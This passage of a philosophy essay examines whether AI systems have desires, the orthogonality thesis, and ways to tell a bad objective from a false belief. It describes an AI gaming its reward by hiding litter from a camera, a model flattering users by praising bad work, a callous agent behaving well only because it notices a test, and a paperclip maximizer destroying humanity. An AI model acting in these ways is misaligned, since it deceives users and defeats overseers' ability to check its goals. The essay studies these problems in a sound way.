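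A different design makes the question harder. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an agent that treats reward as evidence about a "true utility function", which ranks outcomes correctly, and divides its confidence among several candidates for that function. This is meant to prevent "wireheading", in which an agent gets reward by corrupting the reward's source. A robot built this way could receive its point and still doubt that hiding litter was worthwhile, if it had reason to think the camera was unreliable. Since reward can mislead this robot about the value of an outcome, it is more natural to say that the robot represents outcomes as good or bad. But the "true" function is presumably one that its designers would endorse, and their values may be bad.

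If goodness belongs to the attitude of desiring and not to its content, it doesn't matter that the original estimate is only *about* reward. The robot might take an outcome to be good simply because of the way it uses the estimate. Butlin discusses a condition of this kind when he asks which states could be conscious experiences that feel good or bad, though the condition itself doesn't concern consciousness. The state must pick something out and motivate an action that amounts to taking a stance on it, such as pursuing an outcome or backing away from a snake. If conditioning makes you turn left whenever you reach a certain junction, you aren't evaluating the junction. He suggests, more tentatively, that the state should feed into further thinking and not cause action directly.

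By this standard, the numbers that a simple game-playing system attaches to its available actions are more like feelings of motivation than evaluations, because they come at the end of the process. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has a network that scores possible future positions, and these scores affect which moves it considers. Butlin treats this network as a better candidate for making evaluations. Dung draws a similar distinction between habitual and goal-directed control. The robot in the example has learned only that a certain action leads to reward. A more sophisticated robot could predict how the floor would look after each action and then score the prediction. It would then be responding to the value it gives an outcome, and we could say what it was trying to bring about.

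This is somewhat like a desire, but it doesn't settle whether desire involves a judgement of value. Velleman would say that the second robot regards "the floor looks clear" as something to be made true. The robot can be wrong about whether an action will make the floor look clear, or how much reward will follow, without judging whether a clear-looking floor is worth having.

### The three views applied to the robot

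If desires are beliefs about reasons, the robot probably has only a drive, or something like a desire. Its value estimate passes value from ends back to means, which is part of what Gregory expects a belief about reasons to do, but the robot has no beliefs about the good for the estimate to respond to.

If desires are appearances of value, whether the robot has any depends on which version of that view we accept. Hawkins's version requires feelings, and nothing in the example suggests that the robot has them. On the attitude version, a predicted outcome with a high score might count as looking good to the robot. But the robot has no separate opinion about the outcome that could conflict with this appearance, the way our belief about the Müller-Lyer lines conflicts with how they look. So it can't want what it believes to be bad, the way the smoker does.

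If desires involve no judgement of value, it is easier to say that the robot has them. On Smith's theory, the more sophisticated robot wants the floor to look clear as long as it is disposed to do whatever it predicts will have that result. On the reward theory of human desire, it also seems to have this desire, provided that representing a clear floor drives its learning. Smithies would require it to be capable of pleasure.

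### Whether language models have desires

A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Engineers then usually train it to produce answers that people or other models rate highly. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether such models have beliefs and desires. They look for internal states that represent the world and for stable dispositions to act.

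The evidence that models form internal representations is strong. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. A second program then predicted the contents of all sixty-four squares from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. When the researchers left out of the training data all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model played those games just as well as the others. It seems to have been keeping track of the board rather than just repeating memorised sequences.

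Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence about desire less clear. They first assess it using *interpretationism*, the view that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. On this view, a system desires the goals its actions promote and believes whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. A coding agent, a language model with access to programming tools, can break a task into parts, test its work and change its plan when a test fails, so it is natural to say that it wants to finish the program.

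They have three reservations about this. The user's prompt supplies the agent's goal, each session begins with no memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour comes from a mixture of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first two don't seem very serious. An employee can come to care about a project because her manager assigned it to her, and a man with amnesia can want a cup of coffee. The third is more troubling, and is related to what they consider potentially the greatest threat to the idea that language models have minds. Slightly rewording a prompt can make a model behave very differently, and a system that abandons a goal whenever someone rephrases a question hardly seems to have had the goal.

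Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible replies. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent, so that one instance wants to win at chess and has no interest in the poetry that another is writing. Each agent's desire is then roughly the goal in its prompt. Or perhaps a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the model's behaviour, and the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. The model presumably learned this goal in training, and the prompt only indicates what would please. Such a model might praise a bad essay even when its author had asked for honest criticism.

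They conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether language models have desires, and propose testing whether a model keeps the same strategy in a game when the prompt changes. They are more hopeful about evidence for *representationalism*, the view that desires are internal representations that play the right part in producing behaviour, because researchers can examine everything that happens inside a model.

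*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports evidence of this sort from two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The researchers offered the models pairs of tasks and trained a simple program to predict their choices from their internal activity. They found what they call a preference vector, a pattern of activity that represents how favourable a task is to the model in its current context. When a model played an evil character, the pattern changed with its preferences, and in Gemma it controlled which task the model chose.

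This lends some support to the view that language models evaluate their options, and an appearance theorist could say that the tasks look good to the models. But it isn't clear that the preferences belong to the model. An actor playing Iago can keep track of what would suit Iago without wanting any of it. Butlin thinks that such representations have more to do with how models simulate characters than with reinforcement learning. One could reply that the analogy fails if the model, unlike an actor, has no preferences apart from those of its characters. In that case it may have many sets of desires, or none.

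### Agents with written goals

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a bolder claim about *language agents*, which are language models inside a larger program that stores observations, goals and plans as sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One villager's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That agent invited every other villager, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions in its plans.

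In this agent, sentences in a memory file seem to function as beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the agent has both if interpretationism is right, or if beliefs and desires are dispositions to act and think. They argue that it also has both under Jerry Fodor's representationalism, which requires internal states with the right content and causal powers. They accept that the agent would lack desires if desiring something requires being disposed to feel pleasure and the agent isn't conscious.

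In his 2024 reply, according to the lecture slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin accepts that the villagers are agents and represent their goals, but doubts that these goals are desires. Quinn's man also has a state that combines with his beliefs to make him turn on radios, and that state doesn't seem to be enough for a desire. Butlin adds two conditions for having desires. The system must choose its actions by practical reasoning, and it must acquire its desires through a process that tends to make them fit together, as when frustration leads a person to give up one of two conflicting ambitions. The villagers fail the second condition because their designers wrote their goals and they don't revise those goals when they reflect on their memories.

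The second condition seems too strict for individual desires. The exhausted mother's urge to drown her baby fits with nothing else she wants, but Hawkins has good reason to call it a desire. The first condition matters more, and it isn't obvious whether language models meet it. A model trained to continue human writing may have learned to work out what would achieve a goal, or only to write what a person with that goal would write. A successful party is some evidence that the model can work out what would achieve a goal, though people often write about parties, so it may only be imitating what they write.

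### Rich knowledge and thin goals

A more sceptical view is that language models know a great deal but don't care about anything. *Desire homuncularism* describes them using Keith Frankish's phrase "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt". AlphaGo has an elaborate model of the game, but its goal is "thin", meaning that very little ties that goal to anything in the world. A company that cares only about profit has a similar weakness, because someone could satisfy it by altering the figures in a spreadsheet. A volunteer club is harder to fool, because its goals come from its members' varied motives, and someone would have to deceive each member. On this view, only a system whose parts care about things, in some simpler way, can really care about anything.

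The office robot has a thin goal, since one badly placed camera is enough to satisfy it. But a goal that is easy to satisfy in the wrong way is still a goal. A nicotine patch can quiet a smoker's craving without giving her a cigarette, and we don't conclude that she never wanted one. An agent can also use a great deal of knowledge to pursue a thin goal. If the robot learned where every rug and cupboard in the building was, it could hide litter from the camera in many more ways.

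## Whether knowledge and intelligence rule out a bad objective

One might hope that a robot that knew enough would see that hiding litter under rugs is pointless, and stop. One might hope the same of far more capable machines. The standard example is an artificial agent, much cleverer than we are, that tries to make as many paperclips as possible and ends up turning the whole planet, including us, into paperclips. One might think that something so clever would notice that paperclips aren't worth it. A "bad" objective here is a morally bad or worthless one, not just one that the designers didn't intend.

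### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we can't count on intelligence to rule out a bad objective. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. For example, a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, leaving out anything else that rationality may require. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, and would plan to have his operations on Tuesdays. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but points out that the man could still be an excellent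 planner.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't pursue it effectively. He therefore defends a narrower claim that excludes goals that are unmanageably complex or that concern the agent's own intelligence. He argues that anyone who denies even this claim must say that, for some ordinary goal, a human society could not build an efficient agent to pursue it, even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to do so. That is hard to believe of a goal such as making paperclips.

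Both claims are about what is possible. They don't imply that clever agents tend to have strange goals, or that designers can easily give a machine the goal they choose. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a cautious practical claim, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. One could accept this and still expect most intelligent agents to turn out decent.

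### Three ways to do without Hume

The thesis is easiest to accept on the Humean theory of motivation. If beliefs never move an agent without a separate desire, a machine could learn everything about the good and still want what it wanted before. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if the Humean theory is false, and he gives three reasons.

The first is that an agent may have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs move it to do. The smoker's belief that she ought to stop may move her a little by itself, but her craving moves her more. A machine could likewise have a desire for paperclips that is always stronger. This seems right as long as the desire is separate from the agent's beliefs about value, but Gregory denies that it is.

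The second is that a very intelligent agent might never acquire the beliefs that would motivate it. Perhaps some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, but full understanding requires a faculty the machine lacks. In *Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book, a commenter finds this point hard to defeat, because Bostrom need only claim that the machine would be ignorant about the matters we would most like it to understand. The point is harder to apply to a machine that surpasses us at everything, including ethics.

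Third, a mind might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, yet it still steers the world towards some outcome. The office robot comes close to being such a mind, although the commenter has trouble imagining one. The robot's value estimate is somewhat like a belief and somewhat like a desire, and the robot hides the litter whichever we call the estimate.

### Machines that question their goals

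Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think that the usual argument for fearing superintelligent machines uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that a superintelligent machine is a realistic prospect and would be out of our control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. It concludes that such a machine threatens our survival. The first premise is about general intelligence, meaning a greater degree of the intelligence humans have, while the second is only about skill at reaching goals. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on these readings, but argue that the conclusion doesn't follow, because a general intelligence can ask whether its goals are worth having. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

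One could try to repair the argument by using the narrower meaning of intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon reply that a machine with only this kind of intelligence isn't obviously dangerous. A chess program has no information about the world beyond the board. It becomes a threat only if it can reason about that world and work out that it would win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. Once it can reason that broadly, it seems arbitrary to suppose that it couldn't also consider whether winning matters. They give the example of a superhuman Go-playing machine. People who fear such a machine assume that it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but apparently not that it could realise some things are more important than winning at Go.

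Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the machine could consider all these thoughts but would not necessarily accept them, since intelligence also keeps us from believing falsehoods, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If the machine's only goal is to win at Go, he says, "killing all humans has negative utility" is false for it, because it takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins.

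This answer proves too much, because if "bad" in the machine's vocabulary just means "leads to fewer wins", the machine can't disagree with us about whether killing is bad. In the same way, nobody could want what he thought bad if Hobbes were right about the word "good". Häggström's other answer, which is better, is to give "negative utility" a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal, such as a fall in the world's total pleasure minus total suffering. The machine could easily work out that killing everyone would have this effect and still not care about it.

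Müller and Cannon will ask why an intelligent agent wouldn't come to care that its objective is bad. Häggström describes a paperclip maker that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It can compare the two goals only by the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always a mistake. Dung (2024) argues in the same way in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, and in a summary of the article gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason to keep this goal, because if he lost it he might join the other side.

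In exceptional cases, an agent can serve its final goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines a more powerful machine that promises the paperclip maker 10¹⁷ paperclips if it adopts the preservation of ecosystems as its final goal, and threatens to destroy every paperclip if it doesn't. The paperclip maker then changes its goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström replied that if it switched goals for that reason, its goal had never been just to make paperclips. He later conceded that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal, which is partly what is in dispute. Defenders of the guise of the good argue similarly when they insist that a spiteful person must have seen some good in what he did.

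People seem to change their final goals when they reflect. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. But if only those drives are final, it is hard to explain why a hunger striker would starve for a cause. He also suggests, more plausibly, that training may fix a machine's goals by a process that has little to do with its reasoning, even if ours develop differently. In that case, whether a machine can reason its way out of a bad goal depends on how its designers built it as well as on how intelligent it is.

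### Moral learning and freedom

In a 2020 passage that Dung quotes, Peter Railton suggests that the ability to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation may share a root with the ability to respond to evidence. If so, it would be hard to remove the first from a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging the second. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. As Dung understands him, Railton thinks that systems will by default acquire appropriate moral abilities as they become superintelligent. He doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, Bostrom's thesis could be true but have little practical importance.

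Dung objects to the idea that knowledge and intelligence rule out a bad objective, because moral understanding needn't move the agent who has it. A superintelligent machine might write the best papers in ethics and have no interest in acting on their conclusions. The idea has some appeal because a machine that negotiates with people or looks after them has to notice what hurts them and what they consider unfair, and training that dulled it to suffering might make it worse at predicting what they will do. But a torturer also has to notice what hurts people, so this sensitivity doesn't rule out a bad objective.

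Dung's objection succeeds if by "responding" to ethically relevant features Railton means recognising them. If he means being moved by them, he is giving a reason to think that an agent can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals, which is what Dung says a critic of the thesis must do. But the evidence from psychopaths is then rather weak. It suggests that the two capacities go together in human beings, who learn most of what they know from people they depend on. A machine that learns from text and games may be able to learn without caring about anyone.

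*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also rejects the separation of intelligence from values and calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic. It argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This may be true of organisms, but it only shows that learning serves some goal, not that the goal is good. A parasite's learning serves the parasite, and what a paperclip maker learned would likewise depend on what it needed to make paperclips.

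Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen think that trying to fix a machine's values is hopeless for a different reason. According to Blackman, they argue in *Existentialist Risk* that anyone who creates an artificial general intelligence also gives it the intellectual capacity needed for freedom, including the freedom to reject the values it started with. If they are right, the paperclip maker could give up paperclips, but a machine taught to care for people could also stop caring for them. Their argument makes a permanent bad goal less likely, but it doesn't make a good one more likely unless there is some reason to expect free agents to choose well.

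### From moral truth to moral action

Häggström has formulated an argument that would supply such a reason, though he is sceptical of it himself. He discussed moral realism as a challenge to Bostrom's view in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). In the 2021 paper he sets out what the challenge requires:

1. There is an objectively true morality (moral realism).
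2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act in accordance with it.

The third assumption is a very strong form of motivational internalism. If all three are true, a superintelligent paperclip maker will give up its goal, unless making paperclips happens to be morally right. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

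There are some reasons to think that knowledge and intelligence rule out a bad objective. *Against Coercion* (2026) compares moral truths to mathematical ones, and says that if they are real in the same sense, there is a decent chance that humans and machines will agree about them. We would expect alien mathematicians to agree with us that there is no largest prime number. If the badness of suffering is a similar truth, a mind that surpassed ours in every other subject would presumably recognize it too. There also seems to be something wrong with a person who says he understands why torture is wrong but doesn't see why that should matter to him.

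But *Against Coercion* also gives a reason to doubt the third assumption. We can break moral laws, unlike physical laws, and we praise and blame people because they can break them. If so, knowing what morality requires doesn't seem to guarantee doing it.

A superintelligent machine that acted on the true morality might still kill us all. Bostrom has considered the possibility that morality requires us to produce as much pleasure as we can. If it does, the machine would have strong reasons to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains.

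Other positions lie between Häggström's and Bostrom's. Following a suggestion of Armstrong's, Häggström pictures an agent's final goal as moving over time through the space of possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is true, the goal can settle almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is true, it can settle only on what morality prescribes. Perhaps the goal can settle in several places, depending on where it starts. Designers would then have to find a starting point from which it moves towards something acceptable.

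### How many philosophers accept the premises

Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, focusing on those who work on metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. About 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26 per cent anti-realism. On motivation, 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent externalism, the view that a moral judgement need not bring any motivation.

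If realism and internalism were independent of each other, about 27 per cent would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely than others to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower. Many internalists also accept only a weaker claim than Häggström's argument needs. Some say a moral judgement moves people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Many allow that other motives can defeat the motivation, as the smoker's craving defeats her resolution. The survey therefore shows that the premises are respectable, but it gives little support to the third.

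### Whether Dung's reply succeeds

Dung grants internalism in full, rather than one of these weaker versions, but argues that it limits what we may *call* a moral judgement, not what a system may do.

Strong internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give everyone excellent advice and be completely unmoved by it. They say that when she calls lying wrong, she isn't really judging that she ought not to lie. She may mean only that other people call lying "wrong", or she may not fully have the concept. If a superintelligent machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the machine wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung remarks "is not comforting".

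If realism is true, every superintelligence knows the moral truth, and knowing it always moves the knower, then every superintelligence is moved by it. Dung grants realism and internalism for the sake of argument, so he has to deny that intelligence is enough for moral knowledge. His example shows why this is reasonable. "Knowing the moral truth" might mean being able to answer moral questions correctly. A superintelligent machine could surely do that, but internalism doesn't imply that it would care. The phrase might instead mean making genuine moral judgements. According to internalism, these always move whoever makes them, but nobody has shown that intelligence alone enables a machine to make them. The argument seemed compelling because it is easy to confuse these two meanings.

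Refusing to call a machine superintelligent because it has no genuine moral knowledge doesn't make it less dangerous. A physicist who has never seen colours can predict from the wavelengths which paints other people will call red, even if there is something about red that she doesn't know. Similarly, the machine could predict who would object to its plans, and on what moral grounds, without sharing the objection.

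Dung's reply works less well against an internalist who isn't making a claim about concepts. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines internalism as the view that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily connected, either conceptually or metaphysically. On a metaphysical version, moral understanding might necessarily motivate whoever has it, as severe pain perhaps necessarily bothers whoever feels it. Even then, internalism doesn't settle whether a mind could learn everything else about human life without acquiring moral understanding. Answering that would require something like Railton's claim about how moral learning is bound up with other learning.

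So Dung's reply defeats the argument as it stands. Even if the reply fails because the machine does make genuine moral judgements, ordinary internalism implies only that it has *some* motivation to stop. Its desire for paperclips may be stronger than that motivation, so Bostrom's first reason then applies.

Externalists needn't expect machines to behave badly. *Meta-ethics and AI* points out that an externalist can believe an AI might commit itself to a course of action because of its moral judgements, even though those judgements don't motivate it by themselves. The AI might have a separate desire to do what is right, which its designers would have to find a way to give it.

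### Skill and reward

Dung also offers some positive evidence for the orthogonality thesis. Engineers train most advanced systems at least partly by reinforcement learning, which can make a system very good at earning almost any kind of reward that isn't too rare. Even a large and sophisticated system can learn to care, in Dung's undemanding sense, only about a video game score. Some game-playing systems are very good at collecting points by moving in circles, like the agent that kept circling its goal.

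Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether such a simple reward could train a system to handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks. A system that can get all its reward by going in circles has no need to learn much else. If broad ability requires a richer reward, that would limit the goals a highly capable system could have.

Dung also assumes that the reward function determines the system's final goal. The office robot that learned to put litter into anything red, including a postbox, shows that a system may learn to pursue something other than what its trainers rewarded. But this doesn't help Dung's opponents, because it means that a system could end up with a bad goal even if its reward function was good.

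### What the theories of desire add

Häggström's argument works only if judging that something is right leads to wanting it. The guise of the good is the claim that wanting something involves seeing good in it, which does not by itself rule out the paperclip maker. If the machine has desires and the guise of the good is true, paperclips seem good to it, as a growing heap of coins seems good to a miser. The guise of the good rules out only a machine that wants paperclips and sees nothing good in them.

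If desires are beliefs about reasons, the paperclip maker believes that it has overwhelming reason to make paperclips. If there are objective reasons, this belief is false, but the mistake is about value. The machine could know how many people are alive and how much they would suffer, and consistently believe that their suffering gives it no reason to stop. Accurate factual beliefs are therefore compatible with a bad final goal, unless the facts alone would correct the evaluative belief. Müller and Cannon observe that some moral philosophers start from facts. Bentham, for example, began with the fact that people avoid pain. But to conclude that we shouldn't cause pain, it seems we must also believe that what people avoid in this way matters, and the paperclip maker doesn't believe that.

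Still, intelligence offers more protection on this theory than on the others. The argument that the paperclip maker would keep its goal depends on the machine deciding whether to change by asking which choice leads to more paperclips. But beliefs don't usually change that way. A man who wants to sell his house can't go on believing it is sound just because the belief suits him, once he has seen the crack in the wall. If the machine's goal is a belief, and there is evidence against that belief, a machine that weighs evidence very well should lose the goal whether or not this leads to more paperclips. To keep it, the machine would have to avoid the evidence or alter itself so that it no longer responded to it.

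Bostrom's first reason is also much weaker here. If every desire is a belief about reasons and the machine's beliefs about reasons are accurate, it wants paperclips only as much as they are worth wanting, so it has no overriding desire for them. Bostrom can still say that there may be no evidence about ultimate reasons, or that the machine may lack the faculty to appreciate such evidence. He can also say that the machine has a drive rather than a desire, as the office robot probably does. A drive need not change in response to evidence about what is worth doing.

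If desires are appearances of value, even accurate beliefs about value may not rule out a bad objective. Paperclips could still look good to the machine after it had concluded that they were worthless, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are equal. Whether the machine would then resist the attraction depends on whether anything else motivates it. A smoker who resists a cigarette wants to be healthy, or to keep a promise. A machine whose beliefs about value never motivated it would have no motive to resist.

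If desires involve no judgement of value, the machine could know every fact and every moral truth and still want paperclips. This view is compatible with internalism if anyone who judges that she ought to stop also acquires a desire to stop. The machine would then have two conflicting desires, and it would presumably act on the stronger one.

The table shows whether the paperclip maker could have its goal on each view. The last column assumes that it makes genuine moral judgements.

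| What its goal is | Its factual beliefs are accurate | Its beliefs about value are accurate too | Judging that it ought to stop also gives it some motivation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief about reasons | Yes, through a false belief about reasons, unless the facts alone would correct it | No, though a slight desire for paperclips might move it more than it should | The motivation is its belief that it has reason to stop, which its belief about paperclips may outweigh |
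| An appearance of value | Yes, because paperclips look good to it | Yes, if they still look good when it knows better | It has something with which to resist, and may fail |
| A desire with no judgement of value | Yes, without any mistake | Yes, still without any mistake | It has two desires, and the stronger one wins |
| A drive, or something with no human counterpart | Yes | Yes, if it has such beliefs at all | It may have a motive to stop, which the drive may overpower |

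Accurate beliefs about value rule out the goal only in the first row. Müller and Cannon's hopes are therefore most reasonable if Gregory is right about desire and his theory also applies to machines.

### What would settle the dispute

The orthogonality thesis, as a claim about what is possible, needs only one suitable agent for each goal, and Armstrong has made it hard to deny that such an agent could exist. The more important question is what to expect from the systems people build, and experiments could help answer it. If Railton is right, systems trained without regard for how they treat others should fall behind in other ways as their tasks become harder and more varied. Researchers could train similar systems with and without rewards for considerate behaviour, and compare how well they prove theorems or predict events. If the inconsiderate systems did equally well, that would count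 against Railton, although he could reply that the connection appears only at higher levels of intelligence.

A different experiment could help show whether a machine's goals are like beliefs. Researchers could give the machine good and bad arguments about what is worth pursuing, without rewarding it for agreeing, and observe what it does next. If good arguments changed its goals and bad ones that sounded equally persuasive didn't, its goals would be responding to reasons much as beliefs should. If the machine could explain exactly why its goal was worthless but kept pursuing it, the goal would look more like a drive. Internalists could still say that the explanation wasn't a sincere judgement.

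Experiments won't show whether there are objective moral truths, which is one reason Armstrong leaves moral realism aside. Häggström thinks we should instead assign the Tall Order some probability between 0 and 1. Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false, and gives the Tall Order a 20 per cent chance of being true. Even if machines would be completely safe were the Tall Order true, the overall risk is still 8 per cent.

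## Telling a wrong objective from a false belief

We could stipulate that the paperclip maker's factual beliefs were accurate. With a real system, engineers often have to infer both its beliefs and its objective from its behavior. If it does something harmful, it may have a bad objective or a false belief. Better information would help if the problem is a false belief, but it might only make an agent with a bad objective more effective.

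### Three agents and a patch

Suppose an agent that maintains a company's software has to decide whether to ship a patch, a small repair to a program. The patch works with probability 0.2. Shipping it is worth +10 if it works and −5 if it doesn't, and holding it back is worth 0 either way. The expected value of shipping is the average of +10 and −5, weighted by their probabilities.

| Agent | Probability that the patch works | Value of shipping a broken patch | Expected value of shipping | Choice |
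|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.2 | −5 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2 | Holds back |
| Callous | 0.2 | −1 | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1) = +1.2 | Ships |
| Mistaken | 5/9 | −5 | 5/9 × 10 + 4/9 × (−5) ≈ +3.3 | Ships |

The careful agent has accurate beliefs and the right values. The callous agent also has accurate beliefs, but it gives every outcome in the broken state one-fifth of its proper weight. The mistaken agent has the right values but is far too confident in the patch.

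The callous and mistaken agents would also agree on any other decision whose outcome depends only on whether the patch works. An option worth *a* if the patch works and *b* if it is broken has an expected value of 0.2*a* + 0.16*b* for the callous agent and (5/9)*a* + (4/9)*b* for the mistaken one. The mistaken agent's figure is always 25/9 times the callous agent's, so both rank the options in the same order. Expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility in each state, so a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

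Other probabilities would fit as well as 5/9. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) points out that with two possible states, any probability strictly between 0 and 1 fits the same choices if we adjust the utilities to match. An agent that was 99 per cent sure the patch worked, but gave outcomes in the broken state about 79 times their proper weight, would also choose exactly as the callous agent does.

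The two agents match only if the callous one discounts *everything* that happens if the patch is broken. Suppose it discounts only the harm to users and still values its budget fully. We could then offer each agent a choice between a budget increase worth 4 if the patch works and one worth 4.5 if it is broken. The mistaken agent would bet on the patch working, since 5/9 × 4 is more than 4/9 × 4.5, while the callous agent would bet on its being broken. Many misaligned objectives are probably narrow in this way, so side bets are worth trying, although they will not expose every bad objective.

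### Bets and state-dependent utility

Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*, because how much an outcome is worth to someone may depend on the state of the world. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, discusses a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. She wants his expert opinion of her chances, and a decision theorist offers to find out by letting him bet on the result.

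Suppose Mr Smith thinks his wife is as likely to die as to survive, but would enjoy everything half as much if she died. Money he won in that case would be worth half as much to him, so he bets as though she had two chances in three of surviving. A forecast based on his bets would therefore be more hopeful than he is. Yet his bets are consistent and satisfy all the conditions of Savage's classic method for deriving probabilities from choices.

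Some other reactions would show up in his bets. If her death would make him more cautious about money, the size of the prize could affect which event he preferred to bet on. For a prize of 100, he might rather bet on some one-in-ten event that can happen only if she lives than on her death, and for a prize of 9 he might rather bet on her death. But if her death would leave him caring about nothing, he would bet as if he were certain that she would live.

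According to *Belief identification by proxy* (2023), we can reasonably read beliefs off bets in the usual way only if we are confident that the agent has no stake in which state obtains, and we can't tell from ordinary choices whether it has one. This is a problem for anyone investigating a misaligned agent, because they are trying to find out how much it cares about the broken state. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must draw on preferences that go beyond choices, such as hypothetical preferences. Mr Smith can only imagine that his wife's chances are different, but engineers can put an artificial agent through simulated releases in which they have set the chance that a patch works.

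Some philosophers would deny that there is any hidden fact to find. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* contrasts *constructivists*, who treat probabilities as just a way of representing a pattern of preferences, with *realists*, who think that degrees of belief exist in their own right and help cause preferences. For a constructivist, the callous and mistaken agents don't differ if their preferences are the same. But if the agents would respond differently to new information, a constructivist can recognise a difference in their wider pattern of preferences.

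### Correcting the agent's information

An obvious test is to give an agent better information and see whether it stops shipping. Whether this works depends on the kind of information.

Suppose the patch fails an automatic check, and both agents know that a broken patch is three times as likely to fail the check as a working one. The failure divides each agent's odds that the patch works by three, from 1:4 to 1:12 for the callous agent and from 5:4 to 5:12 for the mistaken one. The expected value of shipping is then about −0.15 for the callous agent and −0.59 for the mistaken one, so both hold the patch back. If a broken patch had been only twice as likely to fail the check, both would still have shipped it. Evidence about this one patch never makes the agents act differently, because it changes both agents' odds by the same factor. Stopping after a warning about a bug therefore doesn't show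 that an agent cared properly about users all along.

Suppose instead that both agents handle a long series of similar patches and learn each time whether the patch worked. The mistaken agent starts as if it had already seen five of nine patches work, and adds each new result to this tally. The callous agent already believes that one patch in five works, and the results confirm it.

| New patches seen | Number that worked | Mistaken agent's probability for the next patch | Its expected value of shipping | Callous agent's expected value of shipping |
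|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.56 | +3.3 | +1.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.43 | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.33 | 0 | +1.2 |
| 20 | 4 | 0.31 | −0.3 | +1.2 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.23 | −1.6 | +1.2 |

By the twentieth patch, the mistaken agent has stopped shipping, while the callous agent is still shipping. The test relies on the principle, from *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022), that an agent's actual utility function stays the same when it updates its beliefs about the state of the world. If so, once both agents have the same accurate beliefs, any remaining difference in their choices must come from their values. The test also detects callousness in an agent that is mistaken as well, since that agent would keep shipping after its beliefs became accurate.

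The mistaken agent learns the true rate because it ships patches and sees them fail. A wrongly pessimistic agent would hold back every patch and might never discover its mistake, unless someone showed it results from patches that others had shipped. The test also can't identify some mistaken agents. An agent that is certain every patch has a 5/9 chance of working, whatever happened to the others, will keep shipping forever, just like the callous agent. And a callous agent might stop shipping because it has noticed the test and wants to pass.

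### What the test has to assume

We can therefore learn from the test only if we assume something about how the agent learns and acts. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that we can't infer an agent's goals from its behaviour without some such assumption. They discuss machines inferring what humans want, but the argument also applies to humans inferring what a machine wants.

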